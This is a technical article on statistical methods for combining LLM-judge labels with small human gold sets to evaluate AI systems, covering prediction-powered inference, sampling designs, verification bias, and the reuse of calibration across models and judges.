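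An average can hide subjects in which the judge is stronger than the evaluated model, so the MMLU calculation was repeated for each of the 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger than GPT-4 overall, the factor was below two in every subject. It exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

Replacing the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts with probabilities helped more consistently. The judge, Llama 3.1 405B, scored each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer, which raised the factor for every model tested. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. A version of the factor-two theorem covers graded scores, with agreement measured by the probability that a well-calibrated judge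 assigns to the true label. This version has been proved only for PPI++, so another method might do better.

Dorner and colleagues name other ways around the limit. Verifying an answer can be much easier than producing it, and some tasks have enough data to train a specialised judge. Cheap, weak models also need evaluating, and a strong judge can reduce the number of gold labels needed to evaluate them by more than half.

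The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured factors are out of date. A better judge would raise the factor for the same evaluated models, but the theorem is about the judge relative to the model under evaluation, and those models have improved too. In the more recent Chatbot Arena experiment by Chen, Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 predicted votes between Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with an estimated J of 0.14. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed J when J is positive, so unlimited labels from GPT-5.2 could increase the value of the human votes by at most about 16%. J is probably higher on tasks with clear answers, because differences in people's preferences limit how well any judge can predict a single vote.

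### Counts instead of rates

When the automated tier grows, the percentage margin does not widen, but it covers more responses. In the constructed example, the PPI++ estimate of 5.5% ± 1.5 points means 5,500 ± 1,500 harmful responses in a tier of 100,000. If the judge flagged the same share of ten million, the estimate would be 550,000 ± 150,000.

The number of wrong labels matters when each one does harm, for example when the labels decide which items to remove from a dataset. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the probability of this result would be (1 − e)^300, which falls below 5% once e exceeds about 1%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In an automated tier of ten million labels, this still allows almost 100,000 wrong ones. Finding a single error in the 300 would raise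 the limit to about 1.6%, or 160,000 wrong labels.

If m checks turn up no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/m. The number of checks therefore has to grow in proportion to the size of the automated tier to keep the same limit on the total number of errors.

| Errors to rule out, in ten million labels | Error rate | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 300 |
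| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

In a tier of 100,000, ruling out 1,000 errors takes only 300 checks. These figures assume that the checkers never make mistakes, which becomes implausible at lower error rates. Checkers who mislabel one item in a hundred will report some errors over 30,000 checks even if the judge made none.

Rare kinds of mistake can also be missing from the gold set. If the judge makes a particular mistake on one response in 10,000, a tier of 100,000 contains about ten cases and a tier of ten million contains about 1,000. Either way, a random gold set of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none of them.

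### Subgroups with almost no gold labels

When the automated tier grows, evaluators may want to report separate results for each language, topic or type of user. Ten million responses divided equally among 200 subgroups give 50,000 automated labels for each, enough for a naive margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. But 500 gold labels average only 2.5 per subgroup, and about 8% of subgroups would have none. An evaluator can't estimate the judge's bias from two or three labels, and applying the overall bias to every subgroup can make some estimates worse.

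The vaccine surveys had the same problem. People often run very large surveys to get detailed results for small groups, but the Delphi–Facebook survey's large sample in each state did not ensure accurate comparisons between states. Bradley and colleagues found that in March 2021 it overestimated uptake in individual states by an average of 16 points, and its ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, although the estimates were at least as far off.

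Estimating each of the 200 subgroup rates as precisely as the overall rate would take about 500 gold labels per subgroup, or 100,000 in total, if the judge performed equally well in every subgroup. That total depends on how many separate results the evaluator reports, and it would be the same for an automated tier of one million.

### Borrowing gold labels from other tasks

Evaluators often have many related tasks with only a few gold labels each, and the judge may make similar mistakes on all of them. Averaging the measured bias across tasks would use more labels, but the average is wrong for any task where the judge's bias differs from it. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, looked for a way to share information across tasks without introducing this error.

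One method uses gold labels from other tasks to learn a curve that converts each judge score to the expected human score. It then applies the PPI correction to the converted scores, using only the gold labels from the task of interest. If the curve is wrong for this task, the estimate becomes less precise, but the task's own gold labels still correct the bias. A second version gives more weight to the task's own labels when the tasks differ too much.

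Emmenegger and colleagues proved that only a curved relationship can improve on PPI++ in large samples. Shifting the judge's scores or multiplying them by a constant leaves their correlation with the human scores unchanged, and PPI++ already chooses the best multiplier. The method therefore can't improve on PPI++ in large samples when the judge gives only yes-or-no labels, as in the constructed example, because two points always lie on a straight line.

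The paper applied the method to an audit of 12 language models during the 2024 US presidential election. The audit tested whether a model's answer changed in substance when the prompt described the user's demographics or political views. GPT-5-mini rated how much each pair of answers differed, and a large group of people rated the same pairs. Sharing the curve across tasks narrowed the confidence intervals, which the paper describes as a substantial gain when labels are scarce. But the paper's main plot leaves out the weighting that distinguishes PPI++ from plain PPI, so it doesn't show how much sharing adds to PPI++. Each task also still needs its own gold labels, so the method can't help with a subgroup that has none.

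### Planning the size of a gold set

An evaluator can start by calculating how many human labels would be needed without a judge. To estimate a harmful rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, this is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825. Kim calls this number n* and shows that the required gold set shrinks towards n* × (1 − ρ²) as the judge labels more items. That is the same floor as before, expressed as a number of labels. For a total of N items labelled by the judge, including the gold items, the formula in Kim's paper gives:

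Gold labels needed = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N / n* − ρ²)

With the judge from the constructed example, the evaluator needs about 1,230 gold labels if the judge labels 10,000 responses, 1,156 if it labels 100,000, and 1,148 if it labels ten million. Going from 100,000 to ten million automated labels reduces the number of gold labels needed by eight.

A better judge saves many more human ratings. In one of Kim's examples, a study that would need 200 human ratings alone needs only 65 if ρ² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items. In another, the study would need 100 human ratings alone. Doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human ratings needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

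The correlation is rarely part of a judge's documentation. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate it for yes-or-no labels from the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. The first two numbers, with the share of items the judge flags, give the covariance:

Covariance = sensitivity × true rate − true rate × flagged rate

In the example, this gives 0.036, the same as the gold-set counts. Squaring it and dividing by the variances of the human and judge labels gives the ρ² of 0.37. The evaluator can therefore use published error rates to make a rough plan before collecting any labels, if the judge is likely to perform similarly on the new task.

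Planning for a comparison also requires choosing the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference D between two systems, the formula by Chen, Guo and Li for a large automated tier is:

Gold labels per system = (A + B) × (2.8 / D)²

Here A and B are the values of Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) for the two systems. Detecting a difference between harmful rates of 5% and 4% would take about 6,700 human labels per system without a judge. With a judge whose ρ² is 0.37 on both systems, it would take about 4,200. A gold set of 500 is far too small for this, even if the judge labels ten million responses from each system.

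If both systems answer the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels saved is then approximately the squared correlation between the difference in the judge's two scores and the difference in the two human scores. When the squared correlation is 0.4, about 40% fewer human labels give the same precision. The correlation between these differences can be lower than the correlation between judge and human scores for each system alone, because a judge may recognise which prompts are hard without being able to tell which system handled them better. Gao and colleagues tested six machine translation datasets and found that comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs.

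All these plans depend on an estimate of ρ², which usually comes from a small pilot. If the pilot estimate is 0.7, 60 human ratings with an unlimited automated tier appear to be equivalent to 200 human ratings alone. If the true value is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 120. The value in the constructed example is uncertain because it relies on only 25 harmful responses, of which the judge caught 20. If the judge had caught 17 or 23 with the same false alarms, ρ² would have been 0.28 or 0.47, and a one-point margin would have required about 1,310 or 975 gold labels. It is safer to plan with the lower correlation, because extra gold labels still narrow the interval, while automated labels can't make up for a shortage of gold labels.

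## Choosing which items humans verify

A planned number of gold labels gives the expected precision only if the gold items represent the automated tier. An evaluator can ensure this by drawing them at random, or by giving some items a higher chance of selection and correcting for the unequal chances in the calculation. Other ways of choosing gold items can make a judge look much better than it is.

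### Why the draw should be random

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, whether or not the judge labelled it correctly. The judge's errors, including kinds nobody has thought of, therefore appear in the gold set at their true rate, apart from chance variation that can be estimated with the usual formulas.

A *convenience sample* consists of items that were easy to get, such as the first 500 responses in a log, labels left over from an earlier project, or responses that users complained about. It may happen to represent the tier, but the evaluator cannot calculate how far off it is.

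Meng's identity for large surveys shows how little selection it takes to mislead. The value of interest is now the judge's error on each item, which is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In the constructed example, its standard deviation is 0.22 and the gold set covers 0.5% of the tier, so the identity becomes:

Error in the measured bias = data defect correlation × 14.1 × 0.22

A correlation of −0.01 between an item's inclusion in the gold set and the judge's error would lower the measured bias by 3.1 points, enough to hide the judge's three-point bias. Under random selection, the correlation averages zero and is typically about 0.003 in either direction. This variation produces plain PPI's one-point standard error, which the confidence interval already includes.

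A random sample can also become biased after it is drawn. If annotators skip long conversations and label the next ones instead, the gold set will contain too few long conversations.

### Leaving out the difficult items

Evaluators sometimes prefer clear-cut gold items because people can label them reliably. Suppose 100 of the 500 gold items are borderline, and they account for 16 of the judge's 20 false alarms and 4 of its 5 misses. If evaluators leave them out, the judge makes 5 mistakes on the remaining 400 items. Its agreement rate rises from 95% to 98.8%, and its measured bias falls from 3 percentage points to 0.75. PPI would correct the automated estimate of 9% to 8.25% instead of 6%.

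Dropping the items on which raters disagreed makes the gold set unrepresentative of the automated tier, even if the original draw was random. On HealthBench, it would remove nearly a quarter of the data. The evaluator can't remove the matching items from the automated tier, because nobody has rated those. Keeping the disputed items is better, and the evaluator can report the judge's performance on them separately if useful.

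### Balancing the classes

When harmful responses are rare, an evaluator may want equal numbers of harmful and harmless gold items, but choosing items by their human labels to get this balance distorts the estimates of the agreement rate and the judge's bias.

Balancing by the judge's label is easier, because every item has one, but it distorts different measures. Suppose humans check 250 flagged and 250 passed responses. At the error rates in the constructed example, about 125 of the flags are right and about 3 of the passes are wrong. Unweighted counts from this gold set would give a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 66% and an agreement rate of 74%. The figures for the whole tier would be about 82%, 95% and 95%. The evaluator can still use the gold set, but has to weight the flagged and passed items by their shares of the tier.

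### Checking only what the judge flagged

Doctors face a version of this problem when the reference test is invasive, such as a biopsy. They often perform it only on patients who tested positive on a simpler test, so they seldom discover the cases that the simpler test missed. The resulting distortion, called *verification bias*, usually makes the simpler test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

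Suppose humans in the constructed example check only the 40 gold items that the judge flagged. They find 20 harmful and 20 harmless responses but never see the 5 harmful ones that the judge passed. Sensitivity appears to be 100% (20/20) when it is really 80% (20/25). Specificity appears to be zero because every harmless response they checked was a false alarm. If the evaluator assumes that all the passes are correct, specificity returns to 95.8%, but sensitivity stays at 100% and the estimated harmful rate is 4% instead of 5%. The audits of SWE-Bench Pro had the same gap because reviewers examined only the tasks that a filter had flagged.

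In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction for diagnostic tests that calculates the share of verified patients in each test-result group who are sick, then applies that share to everyone in the group. The correction works if doctors chose whom to verify based only on the test result and other recorded characteristics. It also requires some verified patients with negative results.

An evaluator can meet both conditions by checking passed items at a known rate. Suppose humans check all 40 flagged items and a random tenth of the 460 passed ones, or 46. Each checked pass then counts as ten items, and each flagged item counts as one. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, in which an item selected with probability π gets a weight of 1/π. Each item contributes π × (1/π) = 1 times its value in expectation, so the weighted total is correct on average. The evaluator must know every selection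 probability, and none can be zero.

The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a single check. About 59% of the time, the 46 passes would include none of the five missed responses, and sensitivity would still appear to be 100%. If they included one missed response, it would count as ten, and sensitivity would appear to be 20/30, or 67%. A reliable estimate requires checking many more passes.

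### Dividing the labels between groups

An evaluator can divide items into groups, or *strata*, and sample each one separately to control how many labels each group gets. For an average of human labels, the best choice is Neyman allocation, in which each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of the tier times the standard deviation of the human labels within it.

In the constructed tier, 9% of responses are flagged. Half of these are harmful, so their standard deviation is 0.5. The other 91% passed and have a standard deviation of about 0.10. Multiplying each group's share by its standard deviation gives 0.045 for flagged responses and 0.094 for passed ones, so about a third of the labels should go to flagged responses.

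| Flagged responses checked | Passed responses checked | Standard error of the harmful rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 455 | 0.80 |
| 161 | 339 | 0.62 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.66 |
| 450 | 50 | 1.35 |

A simple average of 500 randomly chosen human labels would have a standard error of 1.02 points. Proportional allocation, in the first row, does about as well as PPI++ on a random gold set. The best split is as precise as about 1,340 random human labels, 2.7 times the number collected. This ratio exceeds the previous section's limit of 1.6 for this judge because that limit assumes randomly chosen gold items. Putting 90% of the labels on flagged responses gives a larger standard error than ignoring the judge.

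However, the best split depends on how often the judge's passes are wrong, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. With that split, humans would also find only about four harmful responses among the 339 passes they check, so an interval based on the normal distribution would be rough.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined stratification with PPI++. They sorted items by the judge's score into ten equal-sized groups, drew a random sample from each, and applied PPI++ within each group with a separate weight for the judge. They then averaged the group estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the data. For fixed judge weights, the resulting estimate is unbiased because each group's gold items are a random sample of that group.

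With proportional allocation, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of PPI++. The two are equal only if neither the average human label nor the average judge label differs between groups. Fisch and colleagues also tested a version that gives more human labels to groups where the judge's confidence scores suggest larger errors. Badly calibrated scores make this version less precise, but its confidence intervals remain valid in large samples.

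Fisch and colleagues report that on Seahorse, a dataset of multilingual summaries, 300 human ratings with this version gave about the same precision as 600 without a judge. The interval widths they cite suggest a smaller gain. In their largest improvement over PPI++ on this dataset, the intervals went from 10% to 20% narrower than the human-only ones, which makes 300 ratings as precise as about 470 without a judge.

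### Labelling what the judge is unsure about

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, set a separate selection probability for each item, proportional to the judge's uncertainty. For yes-or-no labels, the uncertainty is twice the probability the judge gives to its less likely answer. It is one if the judge considers both answers equally likely, and close to zero if the judge is nearly certain. The estimate is:

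Active estimate = average over all items of [judge label + s × (human label − judge label) / π]

Here s is one if a human labelled the item and zero otherwise. Since s/π averages one, the expected value for each item is its human label, even if the judge is wrong or its confidence is badly calibrated. If every item is equally likely to be chosen for human labelling, the method is plain PPI.

Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save over 80% of the labels needed by classical methods, which use human labels alone. This was their most favourable result, and their data came from opinion research, census analysis and protein science.

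The method can fail badly when the judge is confident and wrong. The variance includes a term for each item equal to the judge's squared error times (1/π − 1), which is very large when the item's selection probability π is tiny. Suppose humans can check 500 of 100,000 responses and the average uncertainty is 0.1. A response that the judge rates harmless with 99.9% confidence has an uncertainty of 0.002, so its selection probability is 1 in 10,000. If the response is harmful and a human checks it, its weight of 10,000 raises the estimated harmful rate by ten percentage points.

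If the tier contains 200 such responses, there is about a 98% chance that humans check none of them. The estimate is then 0.2 points too low on average, and the problem can't be detected from the sample. In the other 2% of cases, the estimate is about ten points too high. These 200 responses contribute 1.4 points to the standard error, which is more than the total standard error with 500 random human labels.

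The evaluator can limit the damage by spreading half of the labels evenly over the tier. Every response then has at least a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so one response can shift the estimate by at most 0.4 points, and the same 200 responses contribute only about 0.3 points to the standard error.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès also call active inference brittle when the scores are noisy. OPAL learns a smoother relationship between an item's uncertainty and its probability of selection, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate.

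### Including the price of a label

The methods above take the number of human labels as given. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) proposed a cost-optimal method that also uses the prices of human and automated labels, much as Neyman did for double sampling. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) describes two versions. One uses a small initial sample and the two prices to calculate a single selection probability for all items. The other also uses the judge's uncertainty to set a separate probability for each item.

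The variance formula from Zrnic and Candès shows how a single probability depends on price. If E is the judge's mean squared error, V is the variance of the human labels, and E is smaller than V, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from:

π = √[(E / (V − E)) × (price of a judge label / price of a human label)]

For example, suppose half of the responses are positive and the judge is wrong on 10%, so V is 0.25 and E is 0.10. Humans should check about 8% of the items if a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge label, and about 2.6% if it costs 1,000 times as much. The estimate remains unbiased for the same reason as in active inference, as long as the evaluator sets the probabilities without looking at the labels they will select. In the constructed example, E is slightly larger than V, so plain PPI is not worthwhile at any price.

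### Whether elaborate designs beat a simple one

Liu, Zou and colleagues (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026) tested many of these ideas against a simple alternative. They sorted items into ten groups by judge score, allocated human labels in proportion to group size, and took the weighted average of the human labels without further correction. Their data included three sets of human preferences between model responses, and 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, each labelled for whether the cited evidence supported it. Because humans had already labelled every item, the researchers could reveal about a quarter of the labels at a time and calculate each method's actual error.

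The simple design already used most of the information in the scores. On the preference data, sampling without score groups had a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher than sampling with them. Shuffling the scores among the items removed the advantage of grouping, which suggests that it came from the scores. With the groups in place, the best possible fixed linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1 to 5%.

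Allocating more labels to groups with higher predicted variation had much less consistent results. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut one group's labels from 25 to 5 because the judge scored its answers close to one, although humans accepted only 77% of them. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them more moderate reduced it in 20.

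An evaluator can instead spend the first fifth of the labels on a pilot to find out where human labels vary. But if a group's pilot labels all agree by chance, the group receives few further labels, and the unrepresentative pilot labels keep a large weight in its average. When Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate only 75 to 91% of the time. Averaging the pilot-based allocation with the one based on judge scores lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with using judge scores alone, but the intervals still contained the true rate only 88 to 94% of the time.

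Active sampling did well only against uniform sampling, a weak baseline. A robust version had a lower error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple stratified design for only four. Ordinary active inference beat the stratified design for seven.

Lower error for individual systems did not guarantee a better ranking either. With 250 labels per system, unequal allocation reduced the error for most systems but identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation.

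These results are good evidence for starting with proportional groups, but the comparison had many labels relative to the number of items. With only 100 labels on one preference dataset, splitting each of its four task types into ten score groups left 30 of the 40 groups with two labels each. Five score groups per task type worked better.

### Applying these methods with GLIDE

Martinon and colleagues built GLIDE, an open-source Python library that selects items for human labelling and calculates corrected estimates. They recommend cost-optimal sampling when the labelling prices are known, active sampling when the judge's uncertainty is available, and stratified sampling when the judge's quality varies between known groups of items. For confidence intervals, they recommend the normal approximation with at least 50 human labels, or 50 per group in a stratified design. With fewer, they recommend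 the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

They tested three methods on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labelled as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 65.5% of the conversations risky, 13 percentage points more than the experts. With 100 expert labels, PPI++ was as precise as 143 expert labels used alone. With the same number, active sampling matched the precision of 148 labels, and sampling by application domain matched that of 157. The intervals from all three methods contained the true rate about as often as intended. They did not test cost-optimal sampling in this study.

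The stratified version had only 20 labels per domain on average, well below the library's threshold of 50, so its good performance may not carry over to other data. This result and the comparison by Liu and colleagues both suggest trying simple groups before active sampling, even if the judge's uncertainty is available.

GLIDE's version of Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation of the judge's labels rather than the human labels. If the judge passes every item in a domain, this standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns the domain no human labels, even if the judge has missed every harmful response there. Martinon and colleagues also caution that the library assumes the gold set and the automated tier come from the same population.

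### Selecting items to test a judge

An evaluator deciding only whether to approve a judge needs an estimate of its agreement with humans, not a corrected average. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied this in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, using judges that rate how relevant a document is to a search query. They grouped items by the judge's own label, because the judges made more mistakes with some labels than with others. Humans then checked randomly selected items from each group in proportion to its size, until the estimated 95% margin of error was at most 0.05.

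The paper claims that this reduces human work by up to 85%. The largest saving was for Qwen3 30B on the TREC Robust 2004 collection, where the number of human checks needed to estimate the average size of the judge's rating errors fell from about 824 to 115. That result came from grouping items by both the judge's label and the probability it gave that label. Grouping by label alone saved between 12% and 76%, depending on the model and collection.

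For Cohen's kappa, the method reduced the number of labels needed by at most 20%, and on TREC Robust 2004 it needed more labels than simple random sampling. Its estimates there were also less accurate. For Qwen3 30B, the estimate with three groups averaged 0.13 over ten runs, while the true kappa was 0.21, a difference larger than the intended margin. Merlo and colleagues attribute the extra labels to very uneven groups, since the judges had marked over 85% of the items irrelevant. They also warn that applying formulas for simple random sampling to a stratified sample can produce biased estimates or invalid intervals. When the number of labels is fixed, the stratified formula gives an unbiased estimate of an average error. Stopping when the estimated margin is small adds some risk, because a sample with unusually few errors can end the check too early.

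Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, gave up unbiasedness to estimate the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores more accurately from very few labels. Their method draws 20 random subsets of the desired size and calculates how closely the judge agrees with several other models on each subset. Humans then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset.

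Unell and colleagues compared Metric Match with random selection on 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. Metric Match's average error was 18.7% lower, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It did better in 84% of comparisons when errors were averaged over 40 trials, but in only 54% of individual trials. An evaluator normally selects one subset, so an improvement is far from assured in any one evaluation.

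The proof that the method beats random selection assumes that a subset representative of the judge's agreement with other models also tends to be representative of its agreement with humans. This assumption can fail if the models share mistakes that humans don't make. The method also doesn't provide a confidence interval, and the usual formulas don't apply to a subset selected this way. It is most useful for an early check with 5 or 10 expert labels, when a random sample would be very imprecise. With 50 labels, it beat random selection in only 47 to 53% of individual trials, depending on the measure of correlation.

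## Reusing a gold set for new systems, judges and data

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator who has collected 500 for one model will want to reuse them for the next model, the next judge or next month's responses. But the original random selection does not ensure that the labeled responses represent those drawn from elsewhere.

| What changes | What still holds | What the evaluator must redo |
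|---|---|---|
| A new system is evaluated | The judge's error rates on the old system | Collect human labels on the new system's responses |
| The judge is replaced or updated | The human labels | Run the new judge on the gold set and the tier |
| The incoming items change | The judge's error rates on the old items | Collect human labels on a sample of the new items |
| Developers optimise against the judge | The human labels on earlier responses | Collect human labels on responses made after the optimisation |

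### Using one system's error rates for another

*Shared calibration* uses a judge's error rates on one system's outputs to correct its scores for other systems. An evaluator comparing ten models could then label 500 responses from one model instead of 500 from each, which takes a tenth of the labels.

Shared calibration assumes that the judge's chance of passing an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are then the same for every model, so the Rogan-Gladen estimator can reuse them even if one model is right far more often than another, as Lee and colleagues showed. PPI++ also needs this assumption when it borrows another model's gold labels. Fiedler (2026) proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the only weight that keeps PPI++ unbiased in this case is 1/J, which turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

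There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. One model may make obvious mistakes and another plausible ones. Judges may also favour text from models similar to themselves (self-preference). In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested judges on data from two older search evaluations and found a significant bias towards search systems that rank results with a language model. But they found no bias for or against documents written with a language model's help, contrary to some earlier work. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether a judge will have such a preference, or what it will favour.

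Fiedler's formula for the resulting error applies to any system whose score the evaluator corrects with borrowed rates. If x is that system's true rate and J comes from the system that supplied the gold labels, then:

Bias = [x × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − x) × (change in specificity)] / J

Each change is the judge's value on the new system minus its value on the old one. In the constructed example, suppose a second model also gives harmful responses 5% of the time, but the judge's specificity falls from 95.8% to 93%. The judge then flags 10.7% of responses, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated harmful rate of 8.5%. If sensitivity instead fell by much more, from 80% to 70%, the estimate would only drop to 4.3%, because so few responses are harmful. In a test of accuracy, where most answers are correct, a change in sensitivity usually matters more than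 a change in specificity.

### When the correction reverses a comparison

If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the estimated difference between the models is the difference between the judge's averages, divided by J. Dividing by J restores a gap that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges any gap that exists only because the judge treated the models differently.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by five points. In one series, the judge's J differed by 0.05 between the models while its overall level varied. The shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and did worse at low ones. In another series, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.3 higher for the other. If J were 0.3 for both models, the uncorrected gap would be only 1.5 points, so correction is worthwhile. But once the values differed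 by 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected averages, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with gold labels from each model performed well in both series.

Fiedler then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions served as the gold set and the rest as the test set. The shared correction used only Qwen's gold labels, treating Qwen as an established model and Gemma as a new one with no gold labels.

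In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. The table gives each method's estimate of that difference, with its 95% interval.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
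| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Both judges ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction increased the error, with intervals that still excluded zero. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's. Self-preference doesn't explain this, because Gemma 4 was also much stricter with Gemma 3 than with Qwen. Part of the gap may come from the design, since a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that a careful judge would reject.

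Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09 with Mistral Large and 0.18 with Gemma 4. Dividing by such small values produced intervals about 100 points wide.

PPI++ got the direction of the difference right every time, but all its estimates were more than eight points too high, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. Fiedler blames the poor judges. Chance could also be the cause. PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight, so its estimates depended mostly on the gold labels, which came from the same random third of the questions for all four intervals. If Gemma happened to do unusually well on those questions, that could account for all three misses.

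In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied, with a true difference of +0.3 points. The shared correction estimated the difference at −8.9 and −5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates ranged from −0.9 to −0.4, and all four intervals contained the true value. In law, the naive estimate with Mistral Large was 2.5 points, very close to the true 2.6, but only because the judge overrated both models by similar amounts.

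These results show that shared calibration can fail badly with capable judges, but they come from one benchmark and two small models, so they don't show how often it fails. They also show that an evaluator with only enough labels for one model does better to split them between both models, as with PPI++ in the fourth row of the table.

### What the proposed diagnostics miss

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. A low J makes any correction unstable. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the evaluator should not use the same error rates for both models. In biology, the differences were about 0.29 and 0.35, with intervals far from zero, a clear sign that error rates should not be shared.

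In mathematics, the diagnostics gave no warning. Both intervals included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false difference. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warnings, not as proof that a judge is reliable.

The difference in J can also miss a judge's leniency towards one model, a form self-preference could easily take. A more lenient judge accepts more of that model's correct answers and more of its wrong ones, so sensitivity rises, specificity falls, and J may not change. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 80% on the first model, but 90% and 70% on the second. J is 0.6 for both, but using the first model's calibration for both would overstate the second model's accuracy by about 17 points.

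Fiedler's engineering results show the effect. Mistral Large's specificity was 64% on Gemma's answers and 80% on Qwen's, while its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma's. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2 points. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity did not, so comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem. That comparison would also have revealed Mistral Large's unequal sensitivity in mathematics, but not Gemma 4's failure there.

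All these checks need human labels for responses from both models, so they require much of the labeling that sharing a correction was meant to avoid. As Fiedler notes, they also can't detect whether the gold set differs from the responses being evaluated. An evaluator who has labels for both models will usually do better to correct each model separately than to test whether they can share a correction.

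### Replacing or updating the judge

Switching to a new judge takes the least human work. The human labels describe the responses, so they remain valid, and the evaluator can run the new judge on the same gold items and count its errors. The evaluator must also run it on the whole automated tier, because errors measured for the new judge can't be used to correct the old judge's labels.

None of the old judge's figures, including its bias, carry over to a new judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as judges of pairs of answers. According to its fitted model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B would choose the first of two equally good answers about 75% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 21% of the time. An evaluator who switched between them and kept the old correction would adjust in the wrong direction.

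Small changes to a judge's setup can also make it, in effect, a new judge. Balog and colleagues cite evidence that relevance labels depend on the wording of the prompt. When a judge labels documents in batches, their order also matters, because its earlier ratings influence its later ones. Rewording an instruction or labelling 20 items per request instead of one is therefore a reason to rerun the gold set.

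A supplier may update a judge model without changing its name. The evaluator can catch this without new human labels by sending the judge the same gold items at regular intervals and comparing its answers with the stored ones. If an update changed 1% of all labels at random, a check of 500 items would have a 99% chance of finding at least one change. Some judges also change their answers without any update. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each test question for this reason, but found Gemma 4 highly consistent in early tests. The evaluator should first measure how often repeated runs of the same judge disagree, and react only when changes exceed that rate.

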